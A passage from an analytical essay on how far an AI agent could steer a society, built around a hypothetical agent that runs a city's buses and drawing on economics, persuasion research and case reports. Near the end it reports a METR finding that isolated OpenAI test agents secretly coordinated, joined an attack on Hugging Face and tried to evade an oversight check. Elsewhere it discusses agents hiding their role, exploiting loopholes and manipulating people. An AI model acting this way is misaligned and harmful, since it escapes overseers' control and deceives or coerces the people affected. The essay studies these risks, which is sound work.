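- Reflexivity: people who know that an AI is predicting them may respond to the prediction, and the AI must then predict that response too. It has to cut this regress short somewhere.
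- Combinatorial explosion: the possible combinations of behaviour quickly become too numerous to model. If 20 groups can each respond in three ways, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

Those who argue that AI agents could have only limited control over societies point out that decades of better modelling have not made financial markets reliably predictable over long periods, because traders exploit any pattern they find. They also cite a study in which language models cooperated poorly in repeated games, although this is weak evidence about later models.

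An agent can sometimes overcome these obstacles. The bus agent could reduce the novelty by trying its fares in one district first, though residents may react differently to a trial than to a permanent change. A correct forecast for the bridge was possible despite reflexivity because the drivers' response was simple enough to solve for. An agent whose only goal is total ridership can ignore most of the 3.5 billion combinations if they lead to similar totals. The obstacles are most serious when opponents are watching the agent, have much to gain by surprising it and can easily change their methods.

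The argument also applies mainly to one way of building AI. Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case as a system that can anticipate everything except the response to its own use, so it has this weakness by definition. Their proposed remedy includes testing AI against people and programs that adapt to it. An agent trained that way might cooperate better, but it might also be better at manipulating people who resist. And a system that fails to cooperate may still achieve its goal, as the pricing algorithms show.

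### Finishing before others respond

Trivedi and colleagues observe that an AI company can change a model's policies in days, while people and institutions may need months or years to learn new skills or pass laws. They treat this mismatch as a danger, but it also weakens the claim that exploitation undermines itself. If an agent finds a loophole worth £10,000 a day and the authorities take 90 days to close it, the agent makes £900,000.

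Even fast, motivated opponents can be slow to remove an opportunity. Trivedi and colleagues cite research by Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar on cryptocurrency markets, where large price differences between exchanges often lasted for days even though traders could profit from them. An agent that needs only a brief advantage can therefore do well even if its opponents would eventually defeat it. It can also move on to another loophole when the first one closes.

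An agent's speed helps it less when the other side is also automated. Companies that sell search engine optimisation, for instance, watch for changes in ranking algorithms and quickly adjust their clients' websites. Fast responses can also make a system less stable. Trivedi and colleagues describe studies of electricity grids in which many devices responded to the same price signal by switching on and then off together. This made demand swing much like the traffic on the bridge with a coefficient of 1.2.

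An early success may not last either. A court can order a company to repay money it gained illegally, and a council can restore the old fares at its next meeting. The bus agent's target is two years away, so shopkeepers and taxi firms have plenty of time to respond. Speed helps an agent most when it can finish before others react and they can't undo the result.

### When an agent needs acceptance

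Trivedi and colleagues raise a separate objection that would apply even if an AI could predict every response. Markets, courts and governments depend on people accepting them as legitimate. People may resist, find ways round the rules or stop taking part if an AI imposes decisions they can't challenge. Reasonable people also disagree about what matters, so an AI that optimises one goal settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open.

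Trivedi and colleagues make two claims, neither of which is a formal result. They argue that open societies should not accept control without consent, however good the predictions behind it, and that such control tends to break down in practice. Only the second claim describes a limit on what an agent can achieve, because an agent could ignore the first even if it is right. They support the second mainly with political theory and do not measure how often or how quickly people withdraw their cooperation.

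Whether legitimacy limits an agent depends on how the agent influences people. The bus agent needs the council's approval, drivers who will follow the new rosters and passengers who choose to travel, so it has to keep people reasonably satisfied throughout the two years. A search engine that reorders its adverts needs much less approval, because most users don't notice the change and have little reason to object. An agent that hides its role may avoid opposition until someone finds out, and one that controls something people can't do without may keep their obedience even after losing their approval.

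Legitimacy can also help an agent. If a council openly adopts the agent's plan for a bus lane after a public consultation, opponents may accept a lane they would have blocked if an AI had simply announced it. But the agent gives up some control, since a genuine consultation might change the plan.

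## Knowledge that other people hold

The bus agent could also learn things from a consultation that it has no other way to learn. A driver knows that one of the stops floods in heavy rain. A shopkeeper on the busy road knows how much compensation she would accept for losing her parking, and she has a good reason to ask for more. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central authority could gather and use knowledge like this well enough to run an economy without markets.

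### Computing, collecting and revealing

Sceptics of central planning claim that planners can't compute the answer, can't collect the data, and can't get people to reveal what they know. These three claims are easy to confuse.

The computing problem begins once the data have arrived. Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and the public wants 50 tonnes of coal and 90 tonnes of steel for its own use. The planner has two equations to solve:

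coal = 50 + 0.5 × steel

steel = 90 + 0.1 × coal

The answer is 100 tonnes of each. A real economy has millions of products and so millions of equations, but computers are good at solving equations. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay defending markets, says that the Polish economist Oskar Lange expected an electronic computer to solve a planner's equations in under half a second.

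In a simulation, a planner that already had the data did better than markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. On a combined measure of shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, the planner averaged 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an enhanced one. But the planner knew exactly which products went into making which others, while the simulated firms didn't use this information. In one typical economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm at all. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that choices like these favour the planner and that the results don't show planning to be better in practice.

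In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner would ever have all the data needed to plan an economy. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave this knowledge out because compiling them means treating items that differ in location or quality as identical.

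Markets can use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, though few of them know about the mine. Hayek thought even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices, because otherwise it would have to rework its entire plan after every small change.

Hayek also argued that total output stays stable because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. Even an agent with a coarse goal, such as steering only total output, therefore depends on these people. If it replaced them, it would have to make their adjustments itself.

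The third problem is getting people to reveal what they know. A depot manager may know how many buses he can spare but report fewer to keep some in reserve. The number he can spare is private information, meaning that only he knows it and he may gain by misreporting it.

More computing power greatly weakens the claim that planners can't compute the answer, although hardness results for planning still rule out perfect plans in the worst case. It also helps somewhat with collecting data, because an agent with access to millions of sensor records and messages can read them all, which no office could. But more computing power alone doesn't give the depot manager a reason to report honestly.

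### Scott's forest

The political scientist James C. Scott begins *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with a planning failure in forestry. In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber but had only a rough idea of how much wood their forests held. Foresters sent assistants through sample plots with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. The assistants hammered a matching nail into every tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. The foresters could then estimate the yield of a whole forest from these counts and tables of the wood in a standard tree.

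They then remade the forests to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and replaced the mixture of old trees with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. Such a forest was easy to count, fell and sell. Peasants lost most of the grazing, firewood, food and medicines they had taken from the old forest.

The first crop of spruce grew very well, and foresters in other countries copied the method. But spruce takes about 80 years to mature, and the second crop was often much poorer. The first had drawn nutrients from the rich soil left by the old mixed forest. Clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had removed much of what renewed that soil, and rows of identical trees were also vulnerable to storms and pests. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20% to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and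 introduced ants and spiders to replace some of the animals that had disappeared.

The foresters were accurately measuring the wrong things, so more precise counting wouldn't have saved the forest. A more intelligent planner might have suspected that the soil mattered, but would still have had to wait decades for clear evidence. Scott uses the story to warn against simplifying a complex system to make it easier to manage, and he argues elsewhere in the book that planners undervalue local, practical knowledge. The story is weaker evidence for the second point because it doesn't show that the peasants foresaw the decline. The officials also got much of what they wanted for most of a century, so an agent that cared only about timber income over 50 years would have counted the plan a success.

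### Skills without words and products without precedent

Some knowledge is hard to collect even from people who want to share it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge is called tacit. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. She picks up on his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, and senses that something is wrong, but she couldn't list these cues.

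An AI may not need the list if it can learn from examples. Developers got cars to drive themselves largely by training software on examples instead of explanations, even though Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager is interpreting another person's intentions. It adds that someone has to decide what the training data will include, so a record of loan meetings might contain the words and the accounts but leave out the handshake. This is an obstacle for an AI trained on existing records, but it is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because a bank could install cameras, and the manager misses things too. The institute's essay doesn't compare how well she and an AI predict which borrowers will default, which would be a fair test.

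Some knowledge doesn't exist until someone tries something. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, and it sold extremely well. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, partly because people came to want one only once it existed. Acemoglu (2023) similarly reads Hayek as saying that markets not only pass on information but also discover and even produce it.

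This limit applies to everyone, including Morita, who didn't know whether the Walkman would sell. A clever agent might make better guesses and design more informative trials, but it would still have to make the product, offer it to people and see who bought it.

### Whether AI favours the centre

The strongest recent case that AI makes central planning more feasible comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. If a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood can't leave her head, the chain does better when she owns her café, because ownership gives her a stronger reason to keep learning. If AI can turn that knowledge into data that headquarters can use, central ownership is better whenever:

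λ > 1 + 3α

- λ is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a manager's extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could realise on her own.

If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever λ exceeds 1.6, and it can also win at lower values of λ.

Headquarters may be unable to keep track of every café, so a second version of the model limits how much information it can process. With 100 similar cafés and α still at 0.2, the condition for central ownership requires a λ of about 6 if headquarters can process information about only 20 cafés, and about 1.2 if AI lets it process information about all 100.

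Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that have already moved local decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, that signals take time to travel, and that laws may reserve some decisions for humans. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

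In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. AI could pass this knowledge to a café owner, who might then no longer need the chain. He also expects powerful AI to spread quickly to many people, as computers and mobile phones did. He doubts the "leap" from a model of a firm to conclusions about command economies.

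That doubt seems to me the strongest reply, because a chain that plans everything internally still rents its shops, buys its coffee and hires its staff at prices set in outside markets. Walmart's success shows how large a planned organisation can become within a market, but not that it could do without one. The AI company Thinking Machines went further, citing Hayek to argue that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem as central planners, since productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The Wall Street Journal reported the statement in July 2026, and DBx (2026) quoted it on the blog Cafe Hayek.

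But an agent can gain influence without replacing markets. It can use prices to learn how scarce things are and hire people who have knowledge it lacks. Hayek's argument is a much more serious obstacle to an agent trying to direct every factory and shop than to one trying to own the most profitable company.

### A bargain that no designer can perfect

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves an exact limit that results from the difficulty of getting people to reveal what they know. Suppose someone owns a used minibus that a hotel might buy. The seller's cost, c, is the least she would accept, and the buyer's value, v, is the most the hotel would pay. Each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in units of £10,000, and neither depends on the other. Both sides know these odds, but only the seller knows c and only the buyer knows v.

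Ideally, the sale would go ahead whenever v is greater than c. The average gain, counting cases with no sale as zero, would then be 1/6, or £1,667. No bargaining procedure can achieve this if both people are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money:

1. Under such a procedure, a buyer with value v would buy with probability v, because that is the chance that the seller's cost is lower.
2. He could pretend to value the minibus slightly less in the hope of a better price. To make honesty worthwhile, each small increase in his value must raise his expected gain by that increase times his chance of buying. Adding these up from 0 to v gives v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all possible buyers.
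3. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
4. Together they must gain 1/3 on average, but the sales create only 1/6.

The best feasible procedure therefore gives up some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, among the sales that go ahead, value must exceed cost by at least 1/2 on average. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gap would be 1/3. Dropping the sales with the smallest gaps raises this average, which reaches 1/2 when value exceeds cost by at least 1/4, or £2,500, in every remaining sale. Such sales happen 9/32 of the time, so the overall average gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84% of the ideal 1/6.

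A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both people name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the minibus is worth £4,000 to the seller and £6,000 to the buyer, she asks for £5,167 and he offers £4,833, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at £5,000.

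The theorem holds however intelligent the designer of the procedure is. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could get the same results by asking both people for their values and giving them a reason to answer honestly. Economists call this the revelation principle. A limit that applies to all such schemes therefore applies to every procedure that anyone, including a superintelligence, could invent.

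### How much the limit costs

Greater intelligence adds little in this example. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that fixing the price at £5,000 and letting each person accept or refuse it captures 75% of the ideal gain. The best procedure any mind could design adds only about nine percentage points.

The losses can be larger when costs and values follow other patterns, but they are still limited. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible procedure always achieves at least half of the ideal gain, and that in the worst cases it can do no better than half. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of more complicated markets. In the markets that Kang and Vondrák studied, with many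 buyers and sellers of the same good, the losses disappear as the market grows. The problem is therefore most serious in one-off bargains, such as buying the only plot of land where a new bus depot would fit.

The theorem also assumes that participation is voluntary, meaning that nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part. No outsider can subsidise the trade. The values must be private and independent, and their possible ranges must overlap without gaps. If there are gaps, the problem can disappear. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the distribution of information also matters. For instance, if the two values tend to rise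 and fall together, a designer can use one person's report to check the other's.

### Ways round the theorem

An agent could try to infer people's values from their behaviour. If it learns that the seller's cost is between £3,000 and £4,000 and the buyer's value is between £6,000 and £7,000, both will always accept a price of £5,000. If all it learns is that both figures are between £4,000 and £6,000, the best procedure still captures only 84% of the ideal gain, but the average loss falls from £260 to £52. This is the approach where greater intelligence helps most. Inferring values can also give an agent power over the people it bargains with, since a buyer who knows the seller's cost can offer barely more and keep nearly all the gain.

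An agent needs revealing data to make these inferences, and people may change their behaviour once they know it affects the price, as phone users did in the Kenyan experiment. Unusual bargains also leave few records to learn from, and the shopkeeper has probably never sold her parking space before.

An agent might also exploit people's mistakes. The 84% limit assumes that each person bargains as well as possible given how the other bargains. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) instead models people who misjudge each other in predictable ways, and finds that the best procedures can take advantage of their false beliefs. An agent that understood these errors might partly overcome the limit, at least until people learned from experience.

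Subsidies can make every worthwhile sale happen. One scheme charges the buyer whatever cost the seller reports and pays the seller whatever value the buyer reports. Neither can gain by lying alone, because their own report affects only whether the sale goes ahead. But the subsidy averages £1,667 per pair, as much as the pair gains from trading, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no scheme can make every worthwhile sale happen with a smaller subsidy. The pair could also cheat together. If the seller reports a cost of zero and the buyer reports a value of £10,000, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives £10,000 and they can split the money.

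An agent that controlled the trading platform might prefer to make a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-seeking broker would allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least £5,000. That would halve the ideal gain from trade, so greater control over a market can leave the people in it worse off.

Compelling people to take part removes the need for a subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a scheme that makes every worthwhile trade and balances its budget, but some people can expect to lose by joining. In the minibus example, a buyer who had no use for the minibus and a seller who valued it at the full £10,000 would each expect to lose £833 if the losses were split equally between them. A government might force people to accept such losses, as it can with taxes or the compulsory purchase of land, but an agent without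 such authority can't. People might agree to join before they knew their own values, when they would still expect to gain on average, but someone would have to hold them to the agreement after they found out.

Finally, people could have AI delegates bargain for them. Delegates could save time and avoid mistakes, and might reach the 84% that human negotiators would often miss. But if each delegate serves its owner and keeps her secrets, the revelation principle applies to their negotiation too, however clever they are. They could do better by showing each other proof of their owners' true values, but they would need a reliable way to learn those values, since an owner can lie to her own delegate. Both owners would also have to accept disclosure, and a hotel that desperately needs a minibus would be better off with a delegate that kept this secret.

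## Getting many people to act together

Even if the bus agent knew what everyone involved would accept, it would still have to get them to act. Drivers must learn new routes, a contractor must paint the bus lane, councillors must vote for it, and thousands of residents must leave their cars at home. The agent can persuade people, pay them or use authority over them. Humans already do all of this with mixed results, so the dispute is about how much better a very capable AI would do.

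### Persuading people

To persuade people, an agent needs a way to reach them, a few minutes of their attention and a message that changes their minds. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI can change people's minds once it has their attention.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised average agreement by about 12 points on this scale, which does not mean that 12% of people changed sides.

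Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages. Giving a model personal information about its listener added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models made the most checkable factual claims per conversation, but they also tended to get more of their facts wrong. Computing power used in training is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, but these results don't suggest that persuasiveness rises steeply with intelligence.

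Some of the same researchers then compared AI with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

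| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still finished about four points behind the AI. The debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

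AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from how much it can say rather than from a deeper understanding of people. This counts against the idea that a superintelligence could find one sentence that makes anybody do anything, though it doesn't rule out that later systems will find better arguments. But an agent doesn't need such a sentence if it can hold thousands of competent conversations at once, which no human debater can do. Its opponents, however, can use the same models to argue back.

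### From agreeing to acting

Agreeing with a position takes less effort than acting on it, so a shift in opinion may not lead to any action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign petitions, using eight real petitions and 14,779 adults in the UK. To count as having signed, a person had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

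Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, how much an AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it won, with a correlation of 0.05. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. An agent trying to gather a crowd may therefore do better to find and prompt its existing supporters than to convert its critics.

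In the last of the experiments on expert persuaders, an AI and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to donate real money to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus, a sum few would miss. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

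These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had discussed policy with AI or human persuaders, most of them about ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had heard an appeal for Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

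The bus agent needs commuters to change what they do on hundreds of mornings. None of these experiments asked anyone to make a sacrifice, to keep it up for months or to act together with others. An agent could talk to the same people every week, but nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or make people stop replying.

The researchers also paid people to have these conversations. Suppose 2% of the city's 200,000 residents would spend seven minutes discussing buses with an AI without pay. If the conversation raised the share who signed by 20 percentage points, as in the better of the petition studies, the agent would gain 800 signatures. It could gain another 800 either by becoming twice as persuasive or by getting another 2% of residents to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck in persuading people to act may be getting their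 attention, which depends on both skill and access to the platforms where people talk.

### Paying people

An agent that pays people doesn't need to change their minds. A contractor who thinks a bus lane is a mistake may still be glad to paint it. But the agent needs money, a way to transfer it, and a way to check whether the contractor has done the work.

In 2026, the website RentAHuman attracted attention for letting AI agents hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of such arrangements, quotes an advertisement in which an agent sought someone to meet "my human David" at a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. In February, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted only 303 active listings, 99 of which were submitted through software channels rather than the ordinary web page.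 At least on this site, AI agents were not held back by a shortage of willing people.

Even in those 99 cases, an AI may not have decided to hire someone, because a person can use software to post a request. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, almost all of them on RentAHuman. The requester was labelled as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, which came from only 20 displayed names. Almost half of all the tasks required someone to act in the physical world.

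Once an agent has hired someone, it faces the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you can't fully observe them. (Confusingly, economists call the worker the "agent" and the employer the "principal", so here the AI is the principal.) Suppose the bus agent pays a man £50 to deliver leaflets, and he would give up £40 to avoid the walk. If he throws the leaflets away, he loses the £50 only if the agent finds out. He therefore does better by delivering them only if:

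chance of detection × pay > cost of the effort

If the agent pays £50, it needs more than an 80% chance of catching him, but at £100 anything above 40% is enough. The agent can therefore watch him less if it pays more, though the same leaflets then cost it twice as much.

A more intelligent agent could probably check work more easily. It could, for instance, compare thousands of photographs and notice when two workers had sent the same one. But workers would still have to supply the evidence, which is a burden. Of the listings that YeckehZaare examined, 37% asked for photographs, 31% for proof of identity and 19% for work, availability or evidence on several occasions. Some people will refuse such conditions or ask for more money.

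Checking also works badly when good work is hard to measure. The agent can tell whether a bus driver left the depot on time, but it would be much harder to tell whether he waited for a passenger who was running to catch the bus. If the agent rewards only punctuality, drivers may leave such passengers behind.

The AI is usually working for someone too. Krook describes a chain in which a user gives an AI a task and the AI passes part of it to a worker, who may know nothing about the user's purpose. A misunderstanding or a conflict of interest can arise at each link.

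### Giving orders

A person with authority can get many people to act without persuading or paying each one separately. If the head of a bus company issues a new roster, most drivers will follow it whether or not they like it. The person giving the order needs a position that others recognise and some way to enforce the order. Some orders also need enough legitimacy that people will obey them without enforcement.

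Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents on real businesses, gave limited authority to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models that managed a shop in San Francisco. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna advertised jobs online and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. When one applicant remarked on the camera, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

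Luna managed its staff less well than it recruited them. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its own policies, and humans at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, another employee told Luna to expect them half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna logged as "no issue".

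Luna had trouble remembering its rules and acting on them. It didn't lack information, since lateness is one of the easiest failings for an employer to observe. Developers may well fix this weakness of present systems, but a better memory would not have made Luna the employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers' formal employer was Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay.

Workers may also doubt whether an AI manager can keep its promises. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* advises employers to consider whether an AI agent writing from a company email address could bind the company to a leave arrangement, as a human manager could. Until that is clear, a driver promised extra leave by an AI agent would be wise to ask a human to confirm it, and the agent then has to wait for that confirmation.

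Even a leader whose authority nobody disputes can get people to do only what orders can describe. Bus drivers who dislike a new roster, for example, can slow the whole service without disobeying anyone by following every safety rule to the letter, a tactic known as working to rule.

### Plans that pass through many hands

Suppose the bus plan needs 20 steps, each done by a different person who does it properly 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The plan would therefore fail nearly two times in three, even if the agent had made each step very likely to work.

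This calculation underestimates well-run organisations, where people notice failures and try again. If the agent can give each failed step to a second person, who also succeeds 95% of the time, the step fails only when both do, with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that all 20 steps succeed rises to 0.9975^20, or 95%, and the whole plan would need only one extra attempt on average. An agent that is good at noticing failures and finding substitutes could therefore get reliable results from fairly unreliable people.

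A substitute helps only if they are likely to succeed where the first person failed. If a driver refuses a route because her union opposes the new roster, the next driver will probably refuse it too. If every failure has a cause that also stops the substitute, retries add nothing and the chance of success falls back to 36%. If half of the failures have such a cause, the chance is about 59%. If the union votes against the whole plan, every step that needs a driver fails at once, and even a hundred substitute drivers from the same union wouldn't help.

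The agent might then hire drivers from elsewhere, or bargain with the union and change the plan. More intelligence could help it foresee the objection and design a roster that the drivers would accept. But designing such a roster is a different skill from finding substitutes, and it usually means giving up part of what the agent wanted.

A plan that depends on many people is easier to stop than to carry out. If an agent needs 20 people to each complete a step, its opponents get what they want if any one step fails in a way that nobody can repair. But opponents who want to carry out a rival plan that also needs 20 people face the same odds as the agent.

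### When people wait for each other

People's decisions to join a strike, protest or boycott depend on how many others have already joined. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must be taking part before that person will join.

If 100 residents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 for joining a protest against the bus lane, the person with a threshold of 0 starts alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and those two are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 2. The protest grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

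If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody will join a protest of one, so it ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, and the two groups of residents would look almost identical in a survey. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first group was furious about the bus lane and that the second had one unusual resident.

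An agent could exploit this sensitivity. In the stalled protest, it would need to persuade or pay only one more person to join, and the other 98 would follow. The petition experiments suggest that AI may be quite good at prompting people to act in this way, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause but hadn't yet acted.

But the agent would need detailed data about individuals to know that one more person would be enough, because to an observer, a protest that needs one more person looks much like one that needs ten. Suppose the first 40 residents have thresholds of 0 to 39 as before, but the next ten all have a threshold of 50. The protest stops at 40 people, and recruiting one more brings in nobody else. The agent would have to recruit ten.

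A superintelligent agent that knew only the general pattern of thresholds, even exactly, couldn't say what any particular crowd would do either. If each of the 100 residents is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 99, independently of the others, the expected average is still 49.5. But there is a 37% chance that nobody has a threshold of 0 and the protest never starts, and only about a 3% chance that all 100 people join.

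The agent could learn more from the residents' messages and past behaviour, if it had access to them. But people may not know their own thresholds, and a threshold can change with the weather or with who else is going. When attempts to sway people take little effort and go unnoticed, the agent doesn't need a forecast. It can add one supporter at a time and watch whether others follow. This is another use of feedback control, and it is much riskier when a failed attempt alerts the other side.

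Granovetter's model is an illustration and does not measure real crowds, but in the Music Lab experiment, a few early downloads similarly helped decide which songs became hits. In both cases, the agent's opponents can make small interventions too. For example, a councillor could stop the protest just as effectively as an AI by persuading the second protester to stay at home.

### Whether copies of an AI can replace people

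An agent that can run many copies of itself might need far fewer people, because the copies need no wages and, if they really share a goal, have no principal-agent problem between them.

There is evidence that AI agents can cooperate in large numbers without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The other 500 did not necessarily refuse, because the 700 were the vast majority of the agents in contact with each other at the time. The operation had hundreds of participants less than three days after the first message, and few human organisations could recruit 700 people that quickly. Some of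 the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that OpenAI would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their joint effort into getting round this check, which, as METR understands it, did not exist. Hundreds of people can share a false belief too, but copies of one model are especially likely to make the same errors because they have had the same training. They are therefore poor backups for each other in a 20-step plan, because if one copy fails at a task that is beyond the model, a second will probably fail too.

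All of this cooperation took place on computers, where copies can do all the work themselves. A plan for a city also needs things that copies can't supply.

One obstacle is that AI agents lack legal standing. RentAHuman lets them choose and pay workers, but JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the AI that does the hiring as a person. Andon Labs therefore signed the lease for Luna's shop and employed its staff. This obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because a single willing company could do the same for any number of copies of an agent, although the people who run that company would then have a way to stop them.

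Copies of an agent also can't paint a bus lane or repair an engine, so until robots can do such work cheaply, the agent has to get people to do it. Krook argues that by hiring people, an AI gains everything a human body can do, including the use of the five senses. That is true of simple errands, but the agent depends on the worker's cooperation and has to check the work through whatever evidence the worker sends back.

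Copies also can't consent on anyone's behalf. However many there are, they have no votes on the council and can't agree to a pay deal for the drivers. A legislature could give AI systems the right to sign contracts or hold office, but people would have to vote for that first. Ten thousand copies could talk to all 200,000 residents for ten minutes each in a single evening, but the bus agent would still miss its target if too few residents chose to take the bus.

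## Time, materials and permission as limits on speed

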